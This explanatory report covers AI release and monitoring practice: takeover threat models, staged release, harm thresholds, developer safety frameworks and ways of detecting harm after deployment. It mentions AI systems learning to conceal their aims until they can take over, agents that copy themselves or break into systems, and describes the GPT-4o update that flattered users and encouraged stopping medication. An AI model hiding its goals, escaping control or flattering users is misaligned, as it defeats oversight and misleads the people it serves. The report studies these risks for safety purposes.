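Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) compares the problem to running a space probe. NASA's Viking 1 Mars lander was designed to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to maintain the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. NASA never regained contact and could not correct the error, because the means of repair was part of the system that failed. An off switch for an AI system has the same weakness if the system can reach the switch or persuade the person in charge of it.

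Yudkowsky says that experiments on weaker systems may not teach enough. He denies that they are useless, though critics often take him to mean this. When NASA launched Mars Observer in 1992, it had earlier probes, ground tests and an excellent grasp of the physics to draw on. It still lost the craft three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because of a fuel leak that had built up over eleven months in space.

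The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, rejects a sharp line between "before" and "after". In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he points out that AI abilities have so far grown quickly but continuously, and that different skills pass the human level at different times. He expects many accidents of increasing size long before a system could kill everyone, and thinks developers can learn from them, especially if they deploy their systems in the real world. By then, people with AI tools would also be better at defence and safety research.

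OpenAI's trouble in July 2026 is consistent with this view, since the company noticed the problem in time to pause the model. But the incident shows only that developers can catch a system that fails to hide what it is doing. One commenter on Barak's essay described a case in which gradual progress would not be enough. If systems learned to reliably conceal their aims long before they could take over, researchers could study only the systems too weak to hide, and would have to hope that what they learned also applied to much stronger ones.

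Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, takes a position between the two. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn a great deal from experiments and failures before then. For instance, researchers can study deception in systems that are still bad at it. He worries more about institutions, because companies can probably build profitable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time.

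The disagreement is largely about how much the lessons from weaker systems will apply to systems able to take over. Nobody has measured this, because no system able to take over has existed.

No response, however fast, could correct an AI takeover that killed everyone. About eight billion people would die, so even a one-in-a-million chance of this means an expected loss of 8,000 lives. Testing cannot show that the risk is that low, because nobody can safely run even one trial under the conditions that matter. Even on Christiano's more hopeful view, safety depends on learning enough from earlier failures, so a developer that patches the symptoms of each failure and moves on to a stronger model discards the evidence it will need.

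### Releasing in stages

For less extreme harms, a developer can limit the damage by releasing a system to a few people first. Suppose the safety team recognises the defect that injures 20 people a day at full release only after five injuries, then takes another five days to decide what to do and fix it. At full release, the first five injuries happen within about six hours, and another 100 follow before the fix. If the system is released to a random 1% of users, the first five injuries take about 25 days to appear, but only one more follows before the fix, for a total of six instead of 105.

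Staged release prevents most of the harm that occurs while a company is responding to a fault, but not the injuries the company needs to see before it recognises the fault. Staging also takes time. If a company moves to full release after a week because nothing seems to have gone wrong, it will probably have seen only one or two injuries and missed the problem.

Which small group of users should get access first depends on the harm. A random sample works for accidental errors, such as wrong doses. It works less well for deliberate misuse, because one person with a dangerous capability may be enough to cause a disaster. In that case, early access should go to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. For an agent that might copy itself or break into other systems, the number of users matters less than what the agent can access, so the first stage should keep it off the open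 internet.

Developers can also release open-weight models in stages, but they can withdraw a model only until they publish its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach, in which developers decide how openly to release a model according to its demonstrated safety and the risks of its setting. A developer could first run the model on its own servers, then let approved outsiders try to strip out its safeguards in a controlled environment, and publish the weights only if the worst version they produce is acceptable. Because the developer can't withdraw the weights after that, its decision to publish has to allow for misuse that a few months of supervised access may not have revealed.

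## How a harm threshold is set

A staged release protects people only if the developer has decided what result would stop it from moving to the next stage. That means choosing what to measure and setting a threshold for it.

### Four things to measure

A threshold can apply to harm that has occurred, an estimated risk, a model's capabilities or the rate of a continuing harm.

| Kind of threshold | Example | What someone has to measure |
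|---|---|---|
| Harm that has occurred | One child in hospital after a wrong dose | Injuries, and whether the AI system helped to cause them |
| Estimated risk | More than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal wrong dose this year | The probability and severity of a harm that may never have happened |
| Capability | The model can help a novice make a known biological weapon | Performance in tests |
| Rate of a continuing harm | More than five unsafe doses per million dosing questions | The number of cases, and exposure |

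A limit on past harm is the easiest to defend because it requires no forecast, but people get hurt before the company reaches it. A limit on a rate suits frequent and mostly small errors. Neither helps much with an attack that could kill thousands of people the first time it happens. In that case the threshold has to apply to risk or capability, which can be assessed before the harm occurs.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares those two. Other industries often limit risk directly. US aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. For each year a nuclear plant runs, British regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

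In principle, it is better to limit risk than capabilities, since a capability matters only because of the harm it might lead to. But AI risk is very hard to estimate. There are few past incidents to learn from, nobody understands well why the systems fail, and the companies that know what their models can do lack governments' intelligence on who might misuse them. Developers can test capabilities much more reliably, and before release. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first state how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to help choose a capability threshold, and rely mainly on the capability threshold. They would use the computing power that went into training a model only to pick out models for closer examination.

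An invented example shows how a risk limit can be converted into a capability threshold. Suppose a government will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model enables a certain kind of attack, and expects 50 groups to try. Each group's chance of success must then stay below about 1 in 50,000. If the attack takes five steps and a group using the model completes each step 10% of the time, it completes all five in 1 case in 100,000, which is within the limit. At 15% per step, it completes all five in about 1 case in 13,000, nearly four times the limit. The capability threshold should therefore be a success rate of about 11.5% per step.

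The example also shows how much such a figure depends on the assumed number of groups. If 500 groups tried instead of 50, the model that passed at 10% would be well over the limit, and the developer has no good way of knowing how many groups there are. Koessler and colleagues reviewed company policies in 2024 and found capability thresholds but no clear limits on risk. Companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. Without a risk figure, nobody can tell whether a capability threshold is much too strict or much too lax.

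### What the developers have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework sets two capability levels in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model reaches "High" if it would significantly add to an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it would open up a new kind of route. OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development, and the 2025 text required it to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards.

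In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the second level, Critical, for cybersecurity. On the same day, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring carried a computing overhead of about 20%. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI said that Astra needed stronger safeguards.

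The timing of the rewrite is awkward because a company is supposed to set its threshold before it knows the result. In OpenAI's defence, it had said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. But the people revising the rules in August knew which product the new rules would affect first.

OpenAI has a second set of figures in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements. The framework covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The figure for deaths is at least 40 times lower than in the older document, and the figure for losses is at least 200 times lower. OpenAI (2026) says the older document is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

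Both frameworks cover the decision to release a model in more detail than what happens afterwards. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it promises to check the evidence and review the safeguards. A major change, such as letting customers retrain a model, can require a new assessment. Under the legal framework, OpenAI also monitors for incidents, investigates them and records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. None of these steps depends on a stated number of injuries. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is also a loose standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, objects that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

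Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilization of global systems, but gives no number for it. For new biological and chemical weapons, the benchmark is an event with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. This version took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

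Anthropic has also changed what follows when a model crosses a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry but cannot promise alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

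For models in use, Anthropic mainly commits to explaining its decisions. Every three to six months, it publishes a report on the risks of all its publicly deployed models, including whether it thinks the benefits justify those risks. It must also maintain the protections described in the report or disclose noteworthy departures from them.

Anthropic can pause releases without being obliged to. On 30 November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). That step is more drastic than most thresholds would require, but other companies and the public cannot plan around a pause that depends on Anthropic's own judgment.

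According to Koessler and colleagues, Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework took the same general approach as the other two, setting capability thresholds and requiring extra safeguards to be in place before a model crossed them.

All these documents concern catastrophes. Liver damage in one child is far below every figure in them, and OpenAI and Anthropic deal with lesser harms through other policies, so the pharmacy has to write its own threshold for wrong doses.

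### Choices inside a threshold

Suppose the pharmacy decides to act when there are more than five unsafe doses per million dosing questions. It must still make several choices, each of which can change whether the same events exceed that threshold.

- The pharmacy has to decide which types of harm to include. Its chatbot could also leak medical records or reassure someone who needs an ambulance. A limit that covers more dangers should normally be higher. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together.
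- The unit could be people, events, answers or dollars. California's SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together, as Gomez and colleagues report, whereas the figure of 50 in OpenAI's legal framework covers deaths alone. An accident that paralysed 60 people and killed nobody would exceed the law's number but not OpenAI's, although the framework's broader reference to "severe harm" might still cover it.
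- A time window has to suit the harm. Aviation regulators count per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might fit an AI company's business cycle, but a group could take several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help, and a one-year window would miss it.
- Someone must decide how much the AI system has to contribute. A common legal test asks whether the harm would have happened but for the system. That test alone would include very remote effects, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold could cover only direct ones, which would exclude workers who lose their jobs to AI. Experts disagreed about a similar case at a London meeting in December 2025. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* records that some saw rapid job losses as the normal working of the technology and others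 as a harm that companies should report.
- Vulnerable groups may need a limit of their own. US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. If the pharmacy's chatbot gives four unsafe doses in a million answers, it is within the overall limit. But if only 20,000 of those answers were about children and all four errors were among them, the rate for children is 200 per million.
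- Permanent harm can justify a lower threshold than harm that heals. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, among other conditions. The criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested treat irreversibility separately from severity. They ask in turn whether anyone can contain the harm, regain control, restore the technical system and restore society to its earlier state.
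- Related events can count separately or together. SB 53's figures apply to a single incident, so a company that counted 60 deaths from one fault as 60 incidents would never reach 50.

Where AI makes an existing danger worse, the company also needs a baseline. Koessler and colleagues prefer to count only the added risk, and to express it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. If the baseline already includes rivals' models, a company can argue that its own model adds little risk, the same excuse developers can make for each new open-weight release.

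### How the criteria combine

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at banks and other financial firms, shows how several measures can work together. Firms use its criteria to decide which incidents they must report, but a company could use the same structure to decide when to act. Gomez and colleagues list these thresholds:

- more than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
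- a duration of more than 24 hours
- two or more EU member states affected
- a financial impact of more than €100,000

Under the detailed rules that the European Commission adopted in 2024, an incident is "major" if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two thresholds. The thresholds also cover harms such as lost data and damage to the firm's reputation. The one exception is a malicious break-in that affects a critical service and could lead to data loss, which is major without crossing a second threshold.

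If a bank's payment system fails for an hour in one country, affects 12% of its clients and costs €60,000, the failure crosses only the client threshold. If it also affects clients in a second member state, it crosses two thresholds and counts as major. A failure crosses the client threshold when it affects more than 10% of clients or more than 100,000 clients, and exceeding both figures still counts as crossing one threshold. The percentage covers serious failures at small banks, since 501 people are enough at a bank with 5,000 clients. The absolute number covers failures at very large banks, where 150,000 people can be less than 10% of clients.

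DORA also treats incidents that are too small to count individually as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria. Under a similar rule, the pharmacy would treat forty overdoses caused by the same confusion of pounds and kilograms as a single large failure.

This graduated approach covers events that fall below SB 53's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion, such as Gomez and colleagues' example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. Requiring two thresholds also gives some weight to harm that is moderate in several ways at once. In their tests, two of the ten cases scored 3 out of 5 in several categories of harm, but no category reached 4, and the scoring method didn't add the categories up.

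A developer should not copy DORA's numbers, because they measure disruption to services. A chatbot that gives one fatal answer in one country in ten seconds might cross none of them. For AI systems that can injure people, a death or permanent injury should be enough by itself to cross the threshold, much as a break-in is for banks.

### When acting is worth the cost

None of this says how high the number should be. If the harm has a price, there is a simple rule. Suppose a harm that would cost L will happen with probability p unless the company acts, and that acting costs C and prevents it. Doing nothing costs pL on average, while acting costs C for certain. Acting is therefore better when

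pL > C, or p > C/L

If a $2 million suspension would avert $50 million of harm, the threshold is a 4% chance of harm (2/50). When the harm is 10% likely, doing nothing costs $5 million on average, so the company should suspend the system. When it is 2% likely, doing nothing costs $1 million on average, and it makes more sense to keep the system running while investigating.

A company that follows this rule will often suspend a system that would have done no harm. When the probability of harm is exactly 4%, this is true of 24 out of 25 suspensions. The 25 suspensions cost $50 million and avert one loss of $50 million, so the company breaks even. If the board treats each of the 24 unneeded suspensions as a mistake, managers will learn to wait for stronger evidence, which raises the threshold without anyone deciding to raise it.

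The formula has to count everyone's costs and losses. C includes the pharmacy's lost sales and the trouble caused to customers who were getting good advice. L includes the whole harm, even any part the pharmacy will never pay for. If the pharmacy expects to pay only $10 million of the $50 million, it has a financial incentive to wait until the probability passes 20%.

Only harm that the company can still prevent counts towards L. If half the damage will happen whatever it does, the avoidable loss falls to $25 million and the threshold rises to 8%. A cheaper response lowers the threshold. If the pharmacy can switch off dosing answers alone for $200,000 and avert the same $50 million, it should do so at any probability above 0.4%. A company with such a switch can therefore act on much weaker evidence than one that has to shut down its whole service.

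### Harms without a price

The rule is harder to use when the loss is a child's life. If the pharmacy values a life at $10 million, a $2 million suspension that would prevent one death is worthwhile when the chance of that death is above 20%. If it values a life at $5 million, the threshold is 40%. With either value, the pharmacy would keep the chatbot running at a 15% chance of killing a child, and few parents would accept that.

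Safety regulators often handle this with two limits. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce it. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures would be "grossly disproportionate" to their benefit. Below the lower limit, the operator need do nothing more. This approach, known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), grew out of a British safety law of 1974. It keeps cost out of the decision where the danger is greatest, though critics call it vague, and the middle band does leave room for argument. The pharmacy could, for example, switch off dosing answers whenever the estimated chance of a death within a year exceeded 1 in 1,000, and weigh costs only below that level.

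Other harms, such as discrimination or the humiliation of a faked sexual image, have no agreed price and often no agreed unit. A company can still define what counts as a case and limit the number of cases without converting them into dollars. Koessler and colleagues accept that regulators may want to start with deaths because they are easy to count, but warn against neglecting other harms because they are harder to count.

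Benefits are also hard to value. Shipping regulators worked out how much benefit would justify the risk of one death by looking at aviation, using company revenue to measure benefit to society. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a scientific discovery made with AI may be worth far more to the public than the developer earns from it.

### Who sets the number

A developer knows its system best, but it profits from a high threshold while other people bear much of the harm. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate judges of acceptable risk and encourage companies to experiment with thresholds in the meantime. Even if a regulator set the threshold, companies would still have a reason to produce low estimates of the risk from their own systems, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that the regulator check the estimates or require outside assessors.

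Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries, and few have weighed costs and benefits systematically. Many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. But for an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Differences between the activities may explain some of this 100,000-fold range, but its size suggests that the limits also depend on values that regulators seldom state.

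Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to state the outcome they want before choosing a threshold. People who would bear the harm should have a say in that outcome. US nuclear regulators, for example, held public consultations on their safety goals. Before the chatbot goes live, the pharmacy could similarly publish its limit for children's doses, explain its reasons, and ask parents and paediatricians to comment.

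## What developers, users and outsiders can observe

The pharmacy has to observe its chatbot in use to know whether it has passed the limit of five unsafe doses per million dosing questions. Evidence of harm comes from eight main sources, and no single organisation holds them all.

| Source | Who holds it | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks on conversations | Developer or deployer | Known kinds of misuse and error | Errors that nobody wrote a check for |
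| Human review | Developer or deployer | Context and intent | Conversations that nothing flagged |
| Privacy-preserving usage analysis | Developer | Common patterns, including unexpected ones | Rare cases |
| User complaints and ratings | Developer or deployer; the public, if posted online | Answers that users recognise as bad | Harm that users don't notice, or enjoy |
| Researchers' flaw reports | Researcher and developer | Faults that others can reproduce | How many people a fault has hurt |
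| News-based databases | The public | Dramatic cases | Slow or minor harm |
| Surveys | Whoever runs them | Harm that people never reported | Deaths, and harm that people don't link to AI |
| Official records | Hospitals, police, courts and regulators | Confirmed injuries | Whether AI played a part |

### Watching the conversations

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists the company's automated tools. They include classifiers, which sort text into categories such as threats of violence, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files and so finds only copies of them. A classifier can recognise new wording, but only in categories someone has already thought of, so one that looks for threats would not flag text giving the wrong dose of paracetamol.

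Some warning signs appear only over many messages. Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT consider earlier warning signs. So far, they cover only self-harm and harm to others. A slow, well-meant reduction in an epilepsy drug, like Bowen Wan's, does not fit neatly into either category.

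When a tool flags a conversation, a person may read it. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, under limits on what they may access. They can often tell a novelist from someone planning an attack. But the tools determine which conversations they see, so they seldom discover a new kind of harm.

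Anthropic built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, partly to find problems that nobody had thought to look for. In the system described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), one model identifies the topic of each conversation, software groups similar conversations, and another model writes a title and summary for each group. Staff browse the summaries without reading the chats. In a test on 19,476 invented chats, Clio put 94% into the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, a pattern not visible in any single conversation.

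To protect privacy, Clio discards any group with too few users. It would probably drop ten chats containing wrong doses, or put them in a large group with a harmless title such as "questions about children's medicines". The published results also exclude business customers, so a pharmacy's chatbot would not appear in them. Mistakes are also hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying chats. Anthropic (2026) reports that some research questions worked well on a public set of conversations but produced misleading categories when outside researchers applied them to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

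### Two measurements of people at risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentage of users who show each of three kinds of warning sign. The Decoder converted these percentages into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
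| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

For suicide, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

Later accounts sometimes merge the first two rows. Gomez and colleagues, for example, report that 0.07% of users, or about 500,000 people, have risk factors for "psychosis, mania, or suicidal ideation". In the original post, that figure covers only psychosis and mania, and the figure for suicide is more than twice as large. Adding the two would overstate the total, because some users show both kinds of sign. The share showing at least one must be between 0.15% and 0.22%, or roughly 1.2 to 1.8 million people a week.

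These figures describe users' distress, not harm that ChatGPT caused. Someone may already have suicidal thoughts when they start a conversation, and ChatGPT may give them the number of a crisis line. To measure harm, OpenAI would need to know how often ChatGPT answered such people badly and what happened to them afterwards. OpenAI estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model cut unsatisfactory responses in conversations about suicide by 65%, but it does not give the rate in ordinary use before or after the update. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% of responses to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

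The post gives no margin of error for the prevalence figures and warns that they may "change materially" as methods improve. Signs this rare are hard to count because even a few false alarms can distort the total. Judging the responses is also difficult. Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed on whether they were acceptable only 71–77% of the time.

Anthropic's researchers studied a vaguer kind of harm, disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) counts a conversation as disempowering if it moves someone towards false beliefs, value judgments that are not really their own, or actions that go against their values. For instance, Claude might agree with a user who suspects that his colleagues are spying on him.

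The researchers used Clio on 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on their potential for distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions. The potential for distorted beliefs was severe in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Anthropic puts the rate at about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

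"Potential" means that a conversation could mislead someone, whether or not it did. In 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045–0.052%), users showed signs of having adopted a false belief or acted on one. In another 0.018% (0.016–0.021%), users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, since many people who regret following advice never go back to the chat to say so.

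The narrow intervals account only for sampling error. Errors in the ratings could matter much more. Over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a rating of "severe" meets that standard even where a person would have said "moderate". About 1 in 245 conversations had a moderate potential for distorted beliefs. If Claude had wrongly rated a tenth of these as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the severe cases it reported.

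The two studies don't support a comparison between ChatGPT and Claude, because they count different things in different units. Gomez and colleagues also point out that both studies are snapshots, whereas a limit on a rate requires measuring that rate the same way every week or month.

Outsiders can hardly check either result. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on such company reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, a public collection of real conversations meant to provide such a source. Anthropic has also given outsiders some access, letting three groups each study about 250,000 conversations through Clio. Anthropic could not block findings just because they were inconvenient, but it kept the right to review them for accuracy, privacy and confidential information.

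### Ratings, complaints and the GPT-4o update

Developers receive many ratings because users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in a second. In April 2025, these ratings contributed to OpenAI's release of a bad update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, brief account of the problem, attributes it to giving too much weight to short-term feedback and says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

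OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change rewarded the model in training for the kinds of answers that users gave a thumbs-up. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

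Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including tests of its behaviour. The company's safety tests mostly measured whether the model would help malicious users. None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, and the small number of users who received the update seemed to like it.

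Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh this vague unease against good results from everything it had measured. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

A larger trial would probably not have helped, because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and flattery makes people like answers more. A staged release catches a fault only if the company tracks a measure that the fault makes worse.

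The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained online. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes posts in which the model encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories, and suggests that OpenAI noticed because so many people posted about the same problem. OpenAI says it spent two days monitoring early use, internal signals and user feedback, and that by Sunday the fault was clear. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

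Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when the only evidence was an expert's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try releases early in some cases, improve its A/B measurements and announce even subtle updates. In October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models.

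OpenAI corrected the flattery within five days, which is quick, but it was unusually easy to notice because it affected all kinds of people and produced funny screenshots. If a chatbot gave wrong doses only to parents who entered weights in pounds, news of the error would be unlikely to spread widely online.

Anthropic's data suggest that misleading approval extends beyond one update. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated and found that those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs and so had little reason to complain.

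Written complaints can still reveal faults that nobody at the company anticipated. Dai and colleagues want organisations to collect complaints about a single system, combine them over time and act when a pattern appears. A hospital could ask staff to report errors by an AI note-taking program and discover that it often makes mistakes about medicines that patients must take on a schedule. The US already collects reports of suspected vaccine side effects in this way. Dai and colleagues knew of no widely used public equivalent for AI.

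### Evidence from outside the company

Researchers can find a fault before it hurts anyone, but they cannot see how many users received the faulty answer. Many companies pay researchers to report faults through "bug bounties". Dai and colleagues note that these programmes usually aim to fix each bug separately, not to look for patterns across reports. If a researcher reports that a pharmacy's system confuses pounds and kilograms, the pharmacy should also search its logs for parents who have already received wrong dosing advice.

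The public databases mostly collect news stories. Mengesha and colleagues treat the databases' totals as a minimum and warn that they over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. When the researchers searched the AI Incident Database for US conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 12 entries for 2025. Six concerned individual people, three described safety tests, and three combined many cases. Depending on how the researchers counted the combined entries, the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of the number of people harmed.

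Surveys can reach people who never complained or appeared in the news. Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining survey data on scams with census figures to estimate how many people have been exposed to fraud that uses cloned voices. But a victim may not know that the voice was artificial, and surveys can't include people who have died.

Official records are usually stronger evidence that an injury happened. Mengesha and colleagues put vehicle crash filings and registries of drug side effects in their most reliable group of sources. But official records may not mention AI at all, like the hospital file in the pharmacy example. Monitoring is patchy even for AI that is officially a medical product. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered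 with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release.

### Why developers see the fault and others see the injury

A chat log usually ends before any injury occurs. To connect the pharmacy chatbot's log with the hospital's file, someone has to know that the same parent appears in both. Patient confidentiality and the chatbot's privacy rules make that difficult, for good reasons.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes developers monitoring changes in how a system behaves while the organisations using it monitor clinical safety. It warns that separate data stores may prevent them from combining what they know. The hospital in the example doesn't use the chatbot, so it has no agreement with the developer. As a simple first step, doctors could ask about chatbot use whenever they see an unexplained overdose, and advise the family to save any chatbot conversation.

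Evidence about potential violence is also split between different parties. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), OpenAI's systems detected the account of the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and the company banned her but did not tell the police. OpenAI had seen a possible danger, but the police would have been better able to find out what she was doing offline.

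Gomez and colleagues call this split "detection asymmetry". In most kinds of AI incident, developers have by far the best view of the danger before harm occurs but the least incentive to report it, which is a good argument for compulsory reporting. But more data from developers would not reveal everything. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent media auditors uncovered a cluster of Russian influence campaigns that used AI, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that even a complete view across all developers would have missed the pattern.

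When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer sees neither their questions nor the model's replies. Download figures are a poor measure of use, because one copy might sit unused while another serves a whole hospital. The hospital can keep its own logs, but someone using the model alone at home may leave no record that anyone else can examine. Developers then depend on complaints and on outside researchers, who can download the same model and try to reproduce the fault.

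### What monitoring costs in privacy

Chat logs can reveal harm caused by AI, but sharing them can also harm users, who tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, accepts that policymakers need better information about how people use AI. But it warns that sharing the logs could expose personal details, and that companies may resist because the logs could reveal unsavoury uses of their products.

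Monitoring may also discourage people from seeking help. Al-Sibai, writing for Futurism, described public anger when OpenAI disclosed that it scans conversations and may refer some threats to the police. Someone who fears that a stranger will read the chat may not mention suicidal thoughts, in which case the developer loses the warning sign and the chance to respond well.

Analysing conversations in bulk reduces the privacy risks of monitoring but does not remove them. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio, Anthropic's tool for this kind of analysis, on invented medical chats. It found that an attacker could extract a user's medical history in up to 65% of cases despite Clio's layered protections. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. A separate audit for Anthropic's research programme did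 not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues think the auditors assumed too weak an attacker.

*Urania* (2025) offers a stronger protection called differential privacy, which adds random noise to the analysis so that the results would be almost the same with or without any one conversation. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) uses this method to describe broad trends in requests to Nano Banana, Google's image generator, without the researchers seeing any user's images or chats. The method works for measuring common problems, but the guarantee that protects each user also prevents the system from flagging a single case, such as one injured child, so someone still has to look at individual cases to find rare and severe problems.

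Deleting everything quickly also makes harms harder to study later. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues could study changes over the year only in conversations that users had chosen to rate, which may not be typical. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that a company that does not record failures and exposure from the start may never be able to recover that information.

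A company can often keep much less than the whole conversation. To check doses, the pharmacy needs the drug, the child's weight, the units and the answer, but not the family's name. It could keep the dosing details for a year and delete the rest after a month, unless someone complains. Each chat could also have a reference number that only the customer holds. If the child fell ill, the father could give the number to the hospital or a lawyer, who could use it to retrieve the record of the dose.

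## Telling a real rise in harm from noise

A company with complete logs still has to work out which of the warnings in them are real. When a harm is rare, most warnings about it are false, even if the software that produces them is very accurate.

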